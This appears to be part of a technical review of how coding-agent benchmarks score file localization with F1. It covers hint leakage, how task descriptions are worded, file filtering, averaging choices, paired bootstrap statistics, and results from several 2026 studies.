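Li and colleagues supply hints for every task in FEA-Bench, a benchmark made up only of feature implementation tasks. The brief hints list the signatures of new functions and classes. The detailed hints add their docstrings and any changes the reference patch makes to non-Python files. Those changes often explain how the new code works, but they also reveal which documentation pages the developers edited. This is another reason to exclude those pages when computing F1 over modified files.

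The hints determine how much of the reference file set the agent receives in advance. The first three rows below follow the comparison in *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*.

| Benchmark | Parts of the solution named in the hints | Paths revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Doc2Feat-Bench | New names that appear in both the code and test changes | New files only |
| FEA-Bench | All new functions and classes | Every named part |
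| SWE-Bench Pro | Parts chosen by human annotators | Every named part |
| AInsteinBench | New functions and classes that the tests use | Every named part |

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* proposes a narrower rule for choosing which names to disclose. A program finds the new names in the reference patch and the tests, then keeps only those that one defines and the other uses. The reasoning is that a test can reject a working solution over a name only if the code and the tests share that name in this way, so any other new name can stay hidden and be left to the agent. On 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, this rule discloses an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for an imitation of SWE-Bench Pro's own method.

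By this rule, only 44 of 142 FEA-Bench tasks need hints, because in those the code and the tests share a new name that the agent would have to match. Li and colleagues give agents the names of all new components in every task, explaining that the tests depend on them.

For each selected name, the proposed hint gives what a programmer could read in its declaration. One SWE-Bench Pro task adds a function to Ansible that finds a suitable language setting. Its hint gives the function's name, `get_best_parsable_locale`, its parameters, and the new file where it belongs, `lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py`. Another hint for the same function also specifies which system command to run, which settings to prefer and which error to raise. This fuller hint is thirteen times as long and contains much of the solution.

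On 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which mix features and bug fixes, the short hints raised the share of tasks GPT-5.6 Luna resolved from 55.9% to 73.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 10.3% to 29.4%. On 44 FEA-Bench tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 33 without hints and 35 with them, a difference that could easily be chance because each model tried each task only once. In another test on the 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, adding descriptions of the intended behavior raised DeepSeek's rate from 29.4% to 72.1%. A language model wrote those descriptions while looking at the reference patch, so some of that gain probably comes from leaked solutions.

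Even in a short hint, the file path is the hardest part to justify including. In the study, a model rated how necessary each piece of information was and how much it revealed the solution or directed the agent's work. Signatures and names were rated clearly more necessary than revealing, but the two ratings for file paths were so close that the difference could have been zero.

Naming a file's path in the task gives the agent part of the answer that a file score is meant to measure. But withholding the path may be unfair if a test imports `get_best_parsable_locale` from a particular file, because the test can't work unless the agent puts the function there. An evaluator who wants both a test score and a file score could disclose the path and exclude that file from both the agent's file set and the reference set. In the export example, this would remove `commands/export.py` and leave three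 files for the agent to find.

Hints also make the work less like an ordinary feature request. A user who asks for an export command rarely specifies the name and parameters of an internal function. Hints that specify them take that design decision away from the agent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends that benchmarks report where any added requirements came from and when they were added, because a task with curated requirements differs from the original issue.

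### Rewriting descriptions by hand

People can often repair task descriptions that automatic filters would reject or wrongly accept. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a benchmark of non-functional improvements, such as better documentation or error handling. The screening would work in much the same way for feature tasks.

Xue and colleagues began with 226,955 records, each pairing a merged pull request with one Python file it changed. Automatic checks of code quality and other filters reduced these to 1,215. Two authors independently reviewed each candidate and kept 484, excluding large migrations, changes to public interfaces, and changes that needed substantial outside context. One author wrote a description of each change without revealing the reference patch or the scoring rules, and another checked that it was clear and self-contained. A final selection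 removed tasks that still depended on outside information or that the automatic checks could not score, which left 188.

The resulting tasks are clean but narrow, and only 43 of the 188 change more than one file. The reviewers removed changes to public interfaces, large migrations and work that requires background knowledge, all of which are common in feature development. An evaluator who applied the same rules to features would probably end up with small additions that fit neatly into existing code.

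Even a carefully written task description can be incomplete, as the faults in SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE show. The writer has usually seen the developers' solution, so they can easily overlook a choice that another programmer could reasonably have made differently.

Some benchmarks leave some details out of the first message. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. It is instructed to let the agent decide any detail the task doesn't specify, which normally includes how to organize the files. This is closer to real work than a complete written specification is, but it fits poorly with a score based on matching the developers' exact files.

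The requests in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) are deliberately incomplete. They read like messages from a colleague and routinely omit the file to change, the exact interface and how to handle unusual cases. The agent has to recover what it can from the repository and make reasonable assumptions about the rest. A file score tests whether the agent can find the file to change, so the request can fairly leave it out. The task becomes unfair only if neither the request nor the repository gives any reason to choose the file that the developers changed.

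### Four descriptions of the same change

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of the description directly in a March 2026 study of two repositories, DragonFly (a database) and React (a JavaScript library for user interfaces). They designed their benchmark to test whether tools such as code indexes help agents, so they took a single snapshot of each repository to ensure that an index built from it couldn't contain information from after the snapshot.

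The cutoff date controls the repository's contents but not the model's training data. A model trained after the pull requests were merged may have seen the developers' changes. The snapshot can also lack a file that counts toward the score if one pull request adds the file after the cutoff and a later one edits it.

For the invented export command, the language model's descriptions at the four levels of detail might look like this:

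- Minimal, which is close to the title: "Add an export command."
- Concise, which also identifies the affected component: "Add an export command to the command-line interface."
- Contextual, which adds the purpose or situation but no instructions for the code: "Users want to analyze their expenses in a spreadsheet. Add a command to the command-line interface that writes all stored records to a CSV file."
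- Guided, which includes partial hints about the implementation: "Add a command that writes all stored records to a CSV file. Register it with the existing commands, extend the storage code so that it can return every record, and update the command manual."

The guided version contains no file names, but its phrases point to each of the four reference files. An agent could get a high F1 by matching those phrases to the directory listing, without understanding much of the code.

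The agents in this study named the files they considered relevant but did not edit any. The wording of the task affected F1 much more than the choice among the three models tested. With guided instead of minimal descriptions, the average F1 of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, rose from 0.295 to 0.808 on DragonFly and from 0.234 to 0.808 on React. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 on DragonFly raised F1 by only 0.093 with minimal descriptions and 0.125 with guided ones.

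On DragonFly, all three models improved more between minimal and concise descriptions than at either later step. For Claude Opus 4.6, F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.546 once the description identified the affected component. A developer might easily include this sort of information in a request, and it removes much of the search from the task.

Average scores don't show how often agents missed completely. Sun and colleagues tested three models on 90 React pull requests. Averaged over the models, precision was zero in 60.2% of runs with minimal descriptions, meaning that none of the files the agent named were right. That rate fell to 28.7% with concise descriptions, 18.5% with contextual ones and 3.5% with guided ones. The share of runs in which the agent found every reference file rose from 14.4% with minimal descriptions to 59.8% with guided ones. The exact rates deserve some caution because the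 summary that contains them gives a mean F1 of 0.242 for minimal descriptions, while the main results average 0.206. That discrepancy is too small to account for the overall pattern.

Sun and colleagues recommend contextual descriptions as the standard setting, arguing that minimal ones omit too much and guided ones reveal likely components, functions and directions for the fix. The recommendation is sensible, but the study does not include the exact prompts used to write the descriptions, so another team could follow the same definition of "contextual" and produce considerably easier or harder tasks.

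### Removing file names, paths and new symbols

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents*, used a stricter version of this design in November. They took 50 pull requests from each of the same two projects, with cutoff dates of January 1, 2026 for DragonFly and December 18, 2025 for React. An automatic filter removed file names, paths and newly introduced symbols (the names of functions, classes and similar parts of the code) from the descriptions, a process called lexical sanitization. The study mainly tested whether maps of the code's dependencies help agents, but it also includes results without the maps.

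The table compares those results with the March study. All scores are file-level F1 for Claude Opus 4.6, which named files without editing them.

| Description | DragonFly, March | DragonFly, November | React, March | React, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.295 | 0.344 | 0.234 | 0.207 |
| Concise | 0.546 | 0.439 | 0.510 | 0.265 |
| Contextual | 0.724 | 0.435 | 0.606 | 0.298 |
| Guided | 0.808 | 0.541 | 0.808 | 0.342 |

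With guided descriptions, the same model scored 0.541 instead of 0.808 on DragonFly and 0.342 instead of 0.808 on React. We can't attribute the whole drop to leakage in the earlier descriptions, because the two studies used different samples of pull requests and the agent's setup also seems to have changed. In November, the agent without a code map received the description and the directory tree, while the March study describes an agent that searches the repository and works on it directly. The minimal score on DragonFly was higher in November, which stricter filtering cannot explain.

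Comparing the gains within each study avoids part of this problem, because each study used the same pull requests at all four levels. On DragonFly, moving from minimal to guided descriptions added 0.513 to F1 in March and 0.197 in November. On React, it added 0.574 in March and 0.135 in November. One would expect this pattern if much of the benefit of the longer descriptions had come from names and paths. The pattern doesn't prove this, because an agent that can search the code may also make better use of a detailed description that contains no names.

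Removing names can also make a task less self-contained. In a bug fix, the relevant functions already exist and the agent can often find them from a description of the failure, but a new name may be part of what a feature request asks for. If the filter removes `export` from a request for an export command, the agent might reasonably name the command `csv` and create `commands/csv.py`. It would then miss a reference file because the evaluator withheld the name, and any hidden tests that run the command as `export` would also fail.

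A filter that distinguishes kinds of names would avoid some of this damage. It could remove the paths of existing files, which the agent should find for itself, but keep the names that users will type or call. It could also remove the names of internal functions unless a test depends on them. An automatic filter can't always tell these kinds apart, so a person would need to check the results.

Sanitized descriptions also differ from many requests that people make at work. Sun and colleagues point out that experienced developers often name exact classes, functions or directories when they ask an agent for help, which lets the agent find the files with a simple text search. They argue that their stricter tasks are closer to requests from people who don't know the code, such as new team members or users reporting a problem. An evaluator should choose the version that matches the intended use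 and publish the descriptions with the scores.

Fully sanitizing a task description does not change the names in the repository. An agent asked to save expenses in another format may choose `storage.py` because of its name, without reading it. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) tested reliance on file names in bug localization by replacing the displayed paths with meaningless labels while keeping the bug reports, candidate files and code previews the same. Models that had performed about equally well with the original paths then differed sharply in performance. Informative paths are legitimate evidence, since developers name files after what the files do, but a high file score in a well-organized project may not carry over to one with vague or outdated names.

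## How F1 over modified files is computed

File-level F1 depends only on how the reference file set and the agent file set overlap.

### From two sets of paths to one number

Each path in either set belongs to one of three groups:

- True positives (TP) are files in both sets.
- False positives (FP) are files only in the agent's set.
- False negatives (FN) are files only in the reference set.

Precision is the share of the agent's files that are also in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference files that the agent also has. F1 is their harmonic mean:

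Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a merged pull request adds spreadsheet export to a web service that already exports JSON. It edits `api.py`, `service.py`, `cli.py` and `docs/export.md`, and creates `exporter.py`. An agent given the same task edits the first three files and puts the new code in `export_utils.py`. Three of the agent's four files are also in the pull request, so precision is 3/4. Those three are among the five files in the pull request, so recall is 3/5. F1 is 0.67.

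The denominator in the last version of the formula is the sum of the two sets' sizes, which makes F1 easy to work out by hand. Here F1 is twice the three shared files, divided by 4 + 5. If the agent had also updated the manual page, F1 would have been 8/10, or 0.80. If it had instead put the new code in a file it was already editing, F1 would have been 6/8, or 0.75.

The formula excludes files that neither the agent nor the pull request changed. Counting them would make almost any answer score well. The snapshot of React that Sun and colleagues used in November has 6,525 files, so an agent that changes nothing would match a five-file pull request on about 99.9% of them.

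F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If an agent has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

### Older uses of the same comparison

Researchers compared sets of changed files long before coding agents existed. Change impact analysis tries to predict what else a proposed change to a program will affect. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) takes its terms from earlier work by Bohner. The candidate impact set is the parts a technique predicts, and the actual impact set is the parts the change really affects. The errors are again false positives and false negatives. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (2015) computes precision, recall and their harmonic mean from these two sets, although its sets contain tests instead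 of files.

In *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes*, Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues applied precision and recall to real project histories. Their tool, ROSE, learned which parts of a program developers tend to change together. Given one changed part, it suggested up to ten others, and the evaluation compared these with the other parts developers had changed in the same change. A coding agent has a similar task, but it starts from a description of the feature rather than from one of the changed parts.

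Bug localization studies, which look for the files responsible for a reported bug, have more often evaluated ranked lists. Zhou, Zhang and Lo (2012) reported in *Where should the bugs be fixed?* that their system placed relevant files in the top ten, out of 12,863, for 62.60% of the bugs in Eclipse 3.1. A ranked list has no natural end, so computing F1 requires a cutoff. If a bug involves two files and both are in the top ten, the search succeeds by the top-ten measure, but F1 over all ten files is 0.33.

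To compare rankers and agents fairly, evaluators must choose the cutoff (how many top-ranked files to keep) without looking at the test tasks. Fattha and colleagues divided their tasks into five groups by project and period, and chose the cutoff for each group using only the other four. Keeping the first three files raised F1 from 0.540 to 0.586 for LocAgent, a published file-finding system.

### Which files count

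The formula leaves open which files belong in the two sets. In the spreadsheet example, the choice can raise the score from 0.67 to 1.00 without any change in what the agent did:

| Files counted | Reference files | Agent files | Shared files | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| All except documentation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Existing files only, except documentation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

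Tests usually make the largest difference. The 105 pull requests that Fattha and colleagues used change 727 files in total, but their main reference sets contain only 324 because they leave out tests, changelogs, and files for building, packaging and developer tools. Fattha and colleagues identify the excluded files by path, for example treating anything in a `tests` directory or named `test_*.py` as a test, and apply the same rule to all three projects.

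The evaluator has to filter both sets the same way. Suppose the agent also writes `tests/test_export.py`. If the evaluator removes tests from the reference set but not from the agent's, F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.60, which penalizes the agent for testing its work. Fattha and colleagues filter every method's answers for this reason. They acknowledge that the filter helps agents that list many tests.

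Fattha and colleagues keep documentation files in their main reference sets. This suits their instructions, which ask for documentation, but would not suit FEA-Bench's instructions.

Programs generate some files. For example, a package manager updates the lock file, which records the exact versions of a project's dependencies, when a dependency changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, treats such files as noise, so a fix that touches one source file, a lock file and a generated bundle does not count as a change to several parts of the program. The same reasoning applies to F1, because whether an agent includes the lock file among its modified files may depend only on whether it ran the package manager.

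Some generated files are hard to recognize by path. In the web browser qutebrowser, the manual page `doc/help/settings.asciidoc` is generated from the definitions in `configdata.yml`, and Fattha and colleagues found that the two always change together. Counting both files therefore gives double weight to a single decision.

A pull request may also contain edits unrelated to its purpose. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) manually labeled 1,931 changed parts of programs in 263 bug-fixing commits as the starting point of the change, a consequence of it, or unrelated. File-level F1 normally counts a file as required if it contains any of the three. Labels like these would let evaluators exclude files with only unrelated edits, but someone would have to read every change first.

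Git doesn't record renames. It infers them by comparing the contents of deleted and added files, and the evaluator's settings determine which paths appear in the list of modified files. Suppose the developers edit `api.py` and move `service.py` to `services/export.py` with a few changes, while the agent edits `api.py` and `service.py` in place. F1 is 0.50 if the reference set contains only the new path, 0.80 if it contains both the old and new paths, and 1.00 if the evaluator treats the two paths as one file. I would count a rename as one file, since the agent has found the right code and the new location is a matter of taste.

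Deletions cause less trouble, because the deleted file exists at the base commit and the agent can find it. They are a problem only when agents name files instead of editing them, since an agent asked which files "need edits" may leave out a file that it would delete. For their newer Ansible tasks, Fattha and colleagues avoided both problems by using only pull requests that add or modify files.

When an agent gives a new file a different name from the one in the reference, F1 counts two errors. In the example, `export_utils.py` is a false positive and `exporter.py` is a false negative. If the evaluator removes only `exporter.py` and the manual page from the reference set, the agent's new file still counts as an error and F1 is 0.86. Removing new files from both sets raises F1 to 1.00, but then an agent can create any number of unnecessary files without penalty. Reporting existing and new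 files separately, as Fattha and colleagues do, shows errors on new files without mixing them into the score for existing files.

If an agent modifies no files, its precision is 0/0, so the evaluator needs a rule for this case. Zimmermann and colleagues set precision to 1, reasoning that an empty list contains no wrong suggestions, while *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) sets it to 0. F1 is 0 under both rules as long as the reference set contains a file, but average precision can differ greatly. An agent that gives one perfect answer and nine empty ones has an average precision of 1.00 under the first rule and 0.10 under the second.

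Crashes and timeouts should normally count as empty answers, because leaving them out would reward an agent for failing on hard tasks. Fattha and colleagues do this, but warn that a fault in the evaluator's own software can make an agent look weak, and they recommend reporting how runs ended. If filtering leaves no reference files, the task should be dropped because there is nothing to find. This happened to one of their 105 tasks when they counted only existing files, because the developers' fix contained only new ones.

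### Files edited and files named

F1 is calculated the same way whether an agent edits files or only lists them, but the scores measure different things. *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024) compares the files that agents modified with those in the reference patches, whereas Sun and colleagues tested agents that only named files.

An agent can name a file as needing changes with almost no work, but to edit the file it has to write something there, and it may discover along the way that the file needs no change or that another one does. Its final diff can also contain files it never meant to submit, such as a script it wrote to reproduce a problem. An evaluator has to decide whether to count these files, and probably should if the agent's patch would go to a maintainer as it stands.

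F1 could also be computed over a third set, the files the agent opened. Shayanfar and colleagues measure how widely an agent explores by dividing the number of files it read or edited during a run by the number in its final patch, then taking the logarithm. An agent that opens 20 files and changes 4 has a ratio of 5 before the logarithm. Computing F1 over opened files would penalize this agent for reading the code before changing it.

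Shayanfar and colleagues also compare the number of files in the agent's patch with the number in the reference patch. This shows whether the agent changed more files than the developers did, but two patches that each change four files may have no files in common.

### Averaging over tasks

There are two common ways to combine results across a benchmark's tasks. Task-averaged F1 is the mean of the per-task F1 scores, so each task has equal weight. Pooled F1, also called micro-F1, adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all tasks and computes one F1 score from the totals, so tasks with more files have more weight.

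Suppose an agent changes exactly the right file on a one-file task. On a second task with nine reference files, it changes three files, two of which are in the reference set. Its F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.33, which average 0.67. Pooling the two tasks gives three shared files, four files changed by the agent, and ten reference files, for an F1 of 6/14, or 0.43.

Pooling is also sensitive to a single bad run. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with four reference files each. An agent changes exactly the right files on 99 tasks, but on the last one it runs an automatic formatter and changes 400 files, including the right four. Its task-averaged F1 is 0.99, while its pooled F1 is 0.67.

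Zimmermann and colleagues call the task average user-oriented and pooled F1 system-oriented. The task average is better for predicting how the agent will do on the next request, while pooled F1 is better for estimating how many files it will get right across a large body of work. Fattha and colleagues use pooled F1 as their main score because their tasks have between 1 and 11 reference files, and they also report the task average. Sun and colleagues average over tasks.

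A third calculation is easy to mistake for task-averaged F1. It averages precision and recall over the tasks, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In March, Sun and colleagues reported an average recall of 0.2202, an average precision of 0.2569 and an F1 of 0.2026 for Claude Sonnet 4 on DragonFly with minimal descriptions. The harmonic mean of the two averages is 0.237. The published F1 is lower than both averages, which is impossible for their harmonic mean but normal for an average of per-task F1 scores.

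F1 computed from average precision and average recall can be much higher than the average of per-task F1 scores when precision and recall are high on different tasks. Suppose an agent changes one correct file in a task that needs 20, and 20 files in a task that needs only one of them. F1 is 0.095 on each task. Average precision and average recall are both 0.525, so the F1 computed from them is also 0.525, although the agent did badly on both tasks.

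Opitz and Burst studied this problem for classifiers, where the averages run over categories instead of tasks. They proved that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the average F1 and that the gap can reach 0.5. For n pairs of precision P and recall R, the gap is

Δ = [1 / (n Σₓ(Pₓ + Rₓ))] × Σₓ Σᵧ (PₓRᵧ − PᵧRₓ)² / ((Pₓ + Rₓ)(Pᵧ + Rᵧ))

where the sums run over all pairs in which precision and recall are not both zero. The algebra works for tasks as well. Every term is a square divided by a positive number, so Δ can't be negative, and it is zero only when the ratio of precision to recall is the same on every task where the agent found something.

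The choice can also change which system scores higher. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, making a classifier favor one category raises the F1 of the averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the average F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the average F1 and ask researchers at least to say which one they used. Both are called "macro F1", so the name doesn't identify which one was used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the F1 of the averages is harder to interpret because it multiplies the precision of each category by the recall of all the others.

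For file scores, F1 can differ from the harmonic mean of average precision and recall by as much as the effect under study. In November, Sun and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on React with contextual descriptions. Without a code map, its F1 was 0.298, while the harmonic mean of its average precision and recall would be 0.350, a difference of 0.052. The best code map in the study raised F1 by only 0.041.

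### Simple answers and what they score

A score of 0.5 or 0.6 is hard to judge without knowing what a very simple strategy would get. An agent that changes one correct file, out of n in the reference set, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/n, so

F1 = 2 / (1 + n)

An agent that modifies only one file, and picks a correct one, scores 1.00 when the reference patch changes one file, 0.67 when it changes two, 0.50 when it changes three and 0.33 when it changes five. In SWE-bench Verified, 85.8% of the reference patches change a single file, so this agent would average more than 0.86 there without ever completing a multi-file change. On the original public set of SWE-Bench Pro, where 85.6% of the tasks change at least two files, it could average at most 0.71.

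An agent that names every file scores close to zero. If the web service has 1,000 files at the base commit and the agent names them all, its set contains four of the five reference files, and F1 is 8/1,005, or 0.008. The table compares this with other answers to the same task. Its last column is Jaccard overlap, the number of shared files divided by the number of files in either set.

| Agent file set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard overlap |
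|---|---|---|---|---|
| `api.py`, `service.py`, `cli.py`, `export_utils.py` | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| `api.py` only | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| All five reference files and five others | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All 1,000 existing files | 0.004 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The first and third answers have the same F1, although one misses two of the files the developers changed and the other includes them all but also changes five files the developers didn't. A reviewer would criticize them for different mistakes, which is a good reason to report precision and recall alongside F1.

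F1 also rewards guessing by an agent that only names files. Suppose its answer currently scores F, and another file has probability p of being in the reference set. Adding the file raises the numerator by 2p on average and the denominator by 1, so the expected score rises whenever p is greater than F/2. In the example, F is 0.67, so the agent would gain on average from adding any file with more than a one in three chance of being in the reference set. An agent tuned to this score would name some files that it thinks probably don't need to change.

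More serious baselines use ordinary text search. Fattha and colleagues ranked files with BM25, a standard formula for matching the words of a query to those of a document, and chose the cutoff using other tasks. This baseline reached an F1 of 0.500 on the web application Open Library and 0.448 on qutebrowser without a language model, so an agent's score of 0.5 on those tasks would be unimpressive.

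### Other ways to compare the two sets

On a single task, Jaccard overlap (J) and F1 can each be computed from the other, since F1 = 2J / (1 + J). J is lower than F1 unless both are 0 or both are 1, so a J of 0.50 in one study and an F1 of 0.67 in another may describe the same result. Both measures rank answers to one task in the same order, but their averages over several tasks can rank agents differently. An agent with a J of 0.50 on each of two tasks has a mean J of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.67. An agent with a J of 1.00 on one task and 0.10 on the other has a higher mean J, 0.55, but a lower mean F1, 0.59.

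Recall alone is suitable when extra files do little harm, such as when a search tool collects material for a programmer to read. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memory systems help coding agents, reports the share of reference files that the agent's final patch also changes. The reference excludes the developers' test patch. Since recall doesn't count false positives, a focused patch and one that touches half the repository can get the same score.

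The exact-match rate is the share of tasks with an F1 of 1, meaning the agent named every reference file and no others. Fattha and colleagues use a more lenient rate that allows extra files. It can rank agents differently from F1. OpenAI's Codex had a higher pooled F1 (0.751) than their best agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.695), but it named every reference file on slightly fewer of the 105 tasks, 50.0 compared with 51.3, averaged over three runs.

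The zero-recall rate is the share of tasks on which the agent found none of the reference files, which are exactly the tasks where F1 is zero. In the November study, the best code map reduced this rate from 34.5% to 27.5% on React. This drop is easier to act on than a gain of 0.044 in average F1, because a developer can't build on an answer that includes none of the right files.

### Comparing two agents on a small benchmark

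A benchmark with 50 or 100 pull requests is a small sample of the work an agent might do, so two agents' scores will differ somewhat by chance. The comparison should be paired, which means running both agents on the same tasks and analyzing the difference between their scores on each one. Some tasks are hard for every agent, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that such shared effects cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

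Fattha and colleagues' results show how much a paired comparison helps. Their best Haiku agent had a pooled F1 of 0.695 (95% interval 0.649 to 0.742). When they added helper agents that each specialize in one part of the repository, F1 was 0.664 (0.614 to 0.715). The paired interval for the difference runs from −0.052 to −0.012, which excludes zero, even though the separate intervals overlap so much that the difference looks like noise.

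They calculated these intervals with a paired bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of tasks from the benchmark, of the same size as the original. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute both agents' scores on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

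If each agent ran several times, step 1 keeps all of its runs on a task together, because repeated runs show how much an agent's answers vary but don't add new tasks.

For the same two agents, the mean difference per task was −0.013, with an interval from −0.033 to +0.008. The interval includes zero, so although the helper agents lowered the pooled score, there is no clear evidence that they made the agent worse on a typical task. Because the averaging method can affect the conclusion, the evaluator should choose the main score before seeing the results.

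Many studies also report a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the tasks by the size of the difference between the agents and checks whether one agent's advantage in the ranks is larger than chance would explain. It doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, which is useful because file scores are often exactly 0 or 1. But it tests something slightly different from the mean difference. In the November study, the best code map raised F1 on DragonFly by 0.058 with minimal descriptions. The Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.02, but the bootstrap interval ran from −0.017 to +0.131. One would expect this if the map helped a little on many tasks and hurt badly on a few, so the p-value alone isn't enough to establish the gain.

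That result was also one of eight, since the study covered two projects at four levels of detail. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely at least one will look significant by chance. Fattha and colleagues planned 21 comparisons and adjusted for them with the Holm procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. Applying the procedure to the eight p-values for the best code map against no map leaves three of the five nominally significant gains with p-values below 0.05.

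Tasks that come from the same pull request are not independent either. Sun and colleagues have 200 tasks per project in the November study, but these are 50 pull requests with four descriptions each. An agent that can't find the right part of the code from one description will often fail with the others. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrects for such clusters with a factor called the design effect:

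Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of tasks in a cluster, and ICC measures how similar the differences between the two agents are within a cluster, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four descriptions per pull request and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 200 tasks give as much information as 80 independent ones. Even on a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, grouping the questions by subject changed the conclusion about two closely ranked models. The p-value of 0.0000018 that Sun and colleagues report for all 200 DragonFly tasks is therefore too small, although the gain may well be real. Resampling whole pull requests in the bootstrap avoids this problem.

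With few tasks, the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pass-or-fail benchmarks and found that, with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They also simulated F1 computed from pooled counts. Bootstrap intervals were again too narrow, while Bayesian intervals contained the true value nearly as often as they should.

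Their Bayesian method assumes that each item is independently a true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative. This assumption fits pooled file scores poorly, because files in one pull request tend to be found or missed together. A paired bootstrap over pull requests is still the most practical choice for file-level F1, as long as readers are cautious about intervals that barely exclude zero.

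With 50 pull requests per project, the November study's intervals for the effect of the best code map are 0.08 to 0.15 wide, so a benchmark this size would usually miss a true difference of 0.03 between two agents. A difference that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that the agents are equally good. Halving the width of the intervals takes about four times as many pull requests.

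## How well agents find the files, and which they miss

No benchmark limited to multi-file features reports file-level F1, so the most detailed measurements come from two late-2026 studies, by Fattha and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. Both studies include other changes as well as features, and in both the agents named files without editing them.

### What a small model needs

Fattha and colleagues used 105 tasks from Ansible, Open Library and the browser qutebrowser. Of these, 67 come from SWE-Bench Pro, where roughly half of the tasks are bug fixes, and 38 come from newer Ansible pull requests labeled as bugs or features. The main reference set contains at least two files in 83 of the 105 tasks. The results don't separate bug fixes from features.

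The study asked which parts of an agent matter when the model stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in six configurations:

| Configuration | Pooled F1 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.199 | 1,000 |
| Single agent with Python | 0.598 | 320,000 |
| Coordinator with Python | 0.677 | 650,000 |
| Coordinator with Python and repository tools | 0.695 | 850,000 |
| The same, with a map of specialist agents | 0.684 | 850,000 |
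| The same, with the option to consult the specialists | 0.664 | 1,120,000 |

The model alone was given the issue and answered in one call without seeing the repository, so it had to guess the project's layout from memory. Of the paths it named, 36% were source files that did not already exist and that the developers did not create. On Open Library, its F1 was 0.099, and it often left out the top folder, writing `catalog/` instead of `openlibrary/catalog/`.

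In the second configuration, the model worked in an interactive Python session. It could list folders, search the code and open files, and it saw the result of each action before choosing the next. This tripled F1, by far the largest gain in the study.

The coordinator in the third configuration is also a single agent with Python, but it runs in a different scaffold. The model calls Python through its built-in tool interface instead of writing commands as text for a program to extract, and it has a different prompt and a higher turn limit. F1 rose by 0.079, but several things changed at once and token use doubled, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

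The repository tools read files, search the code, list folders and outline the classes in a file, and they limit how much text each call returns. Adding them raised F1 by 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to +0.039. The effect was small because, without the tools, the model wrote Python code that did the same things. Adding the tools is the only step in the sequence that changes a single component.

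### Why specialist agents did not help

The last two configurations add a registry of specialists. Before the tasks begin, the coordinator looks through the repository and divides it into areas, each a set of folders that serves one purpose. For example, `lib/ansible/galaxy/` contains the code for Ansible's package-sharing tool. A separate specialist agent reads each area and writes a summary. The Ansible registries each had between 8 and 45 specialists.

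In the fifth configuration, the coordinator sees one line about each specialist but can't contact any of them. In the sixth, it can send them questions. Each specialist then searches its own folders and suggests files without seeing the others' suggestions.

The complete system scored 0.031 lower than the coordinator without a registry, possibly because the coordinator consulted the specialists on only 49% of the tasks. Fattha and colleagues tested this by instructing it to consult them every time. It did so on 96% of the tasks, and F1 was 0.676, still below the 0.695 it reached without the specialists. The team ran this variant only once, so a small benefit remains possible.

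More likely, the specialists had little to add because they used the same model and tools as the coordinator, on folders the coordinator could read itself. Each specialist also saw only its own area, while a change to several files often crosses areas. Dividing the work might be more useful in a repository too large for one agent to explore, but the study didn't include one that large.

Giving the coordinator a starting list of candidate files from Agentless, a cheaper system, helped no more than the specialists did. It changed F1 by 0.006. Merging the two systems' final answers raised recall to 0.734 but added so many wrong files that F1 fell to 0.509.

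### Published systems and larger models

Fattha and colleagues also ran four published file-finding systems with Claude Haiku 4.5. The best was LocAgent, which builds a graph of the repository's folders, files, classes and functions and has an agent search it. Its F1 was 0.586 with the cutoff chosen on other tasks. The other three scored between 0.382 and 0.429.

These systems consider only Python files, which explains only part of the gap. When only Python files count, LocAgent still scores 0.647, against 0.719 for the coordinator with repository tools. The Python-only systems were also tuned for larger models and might do better with them.

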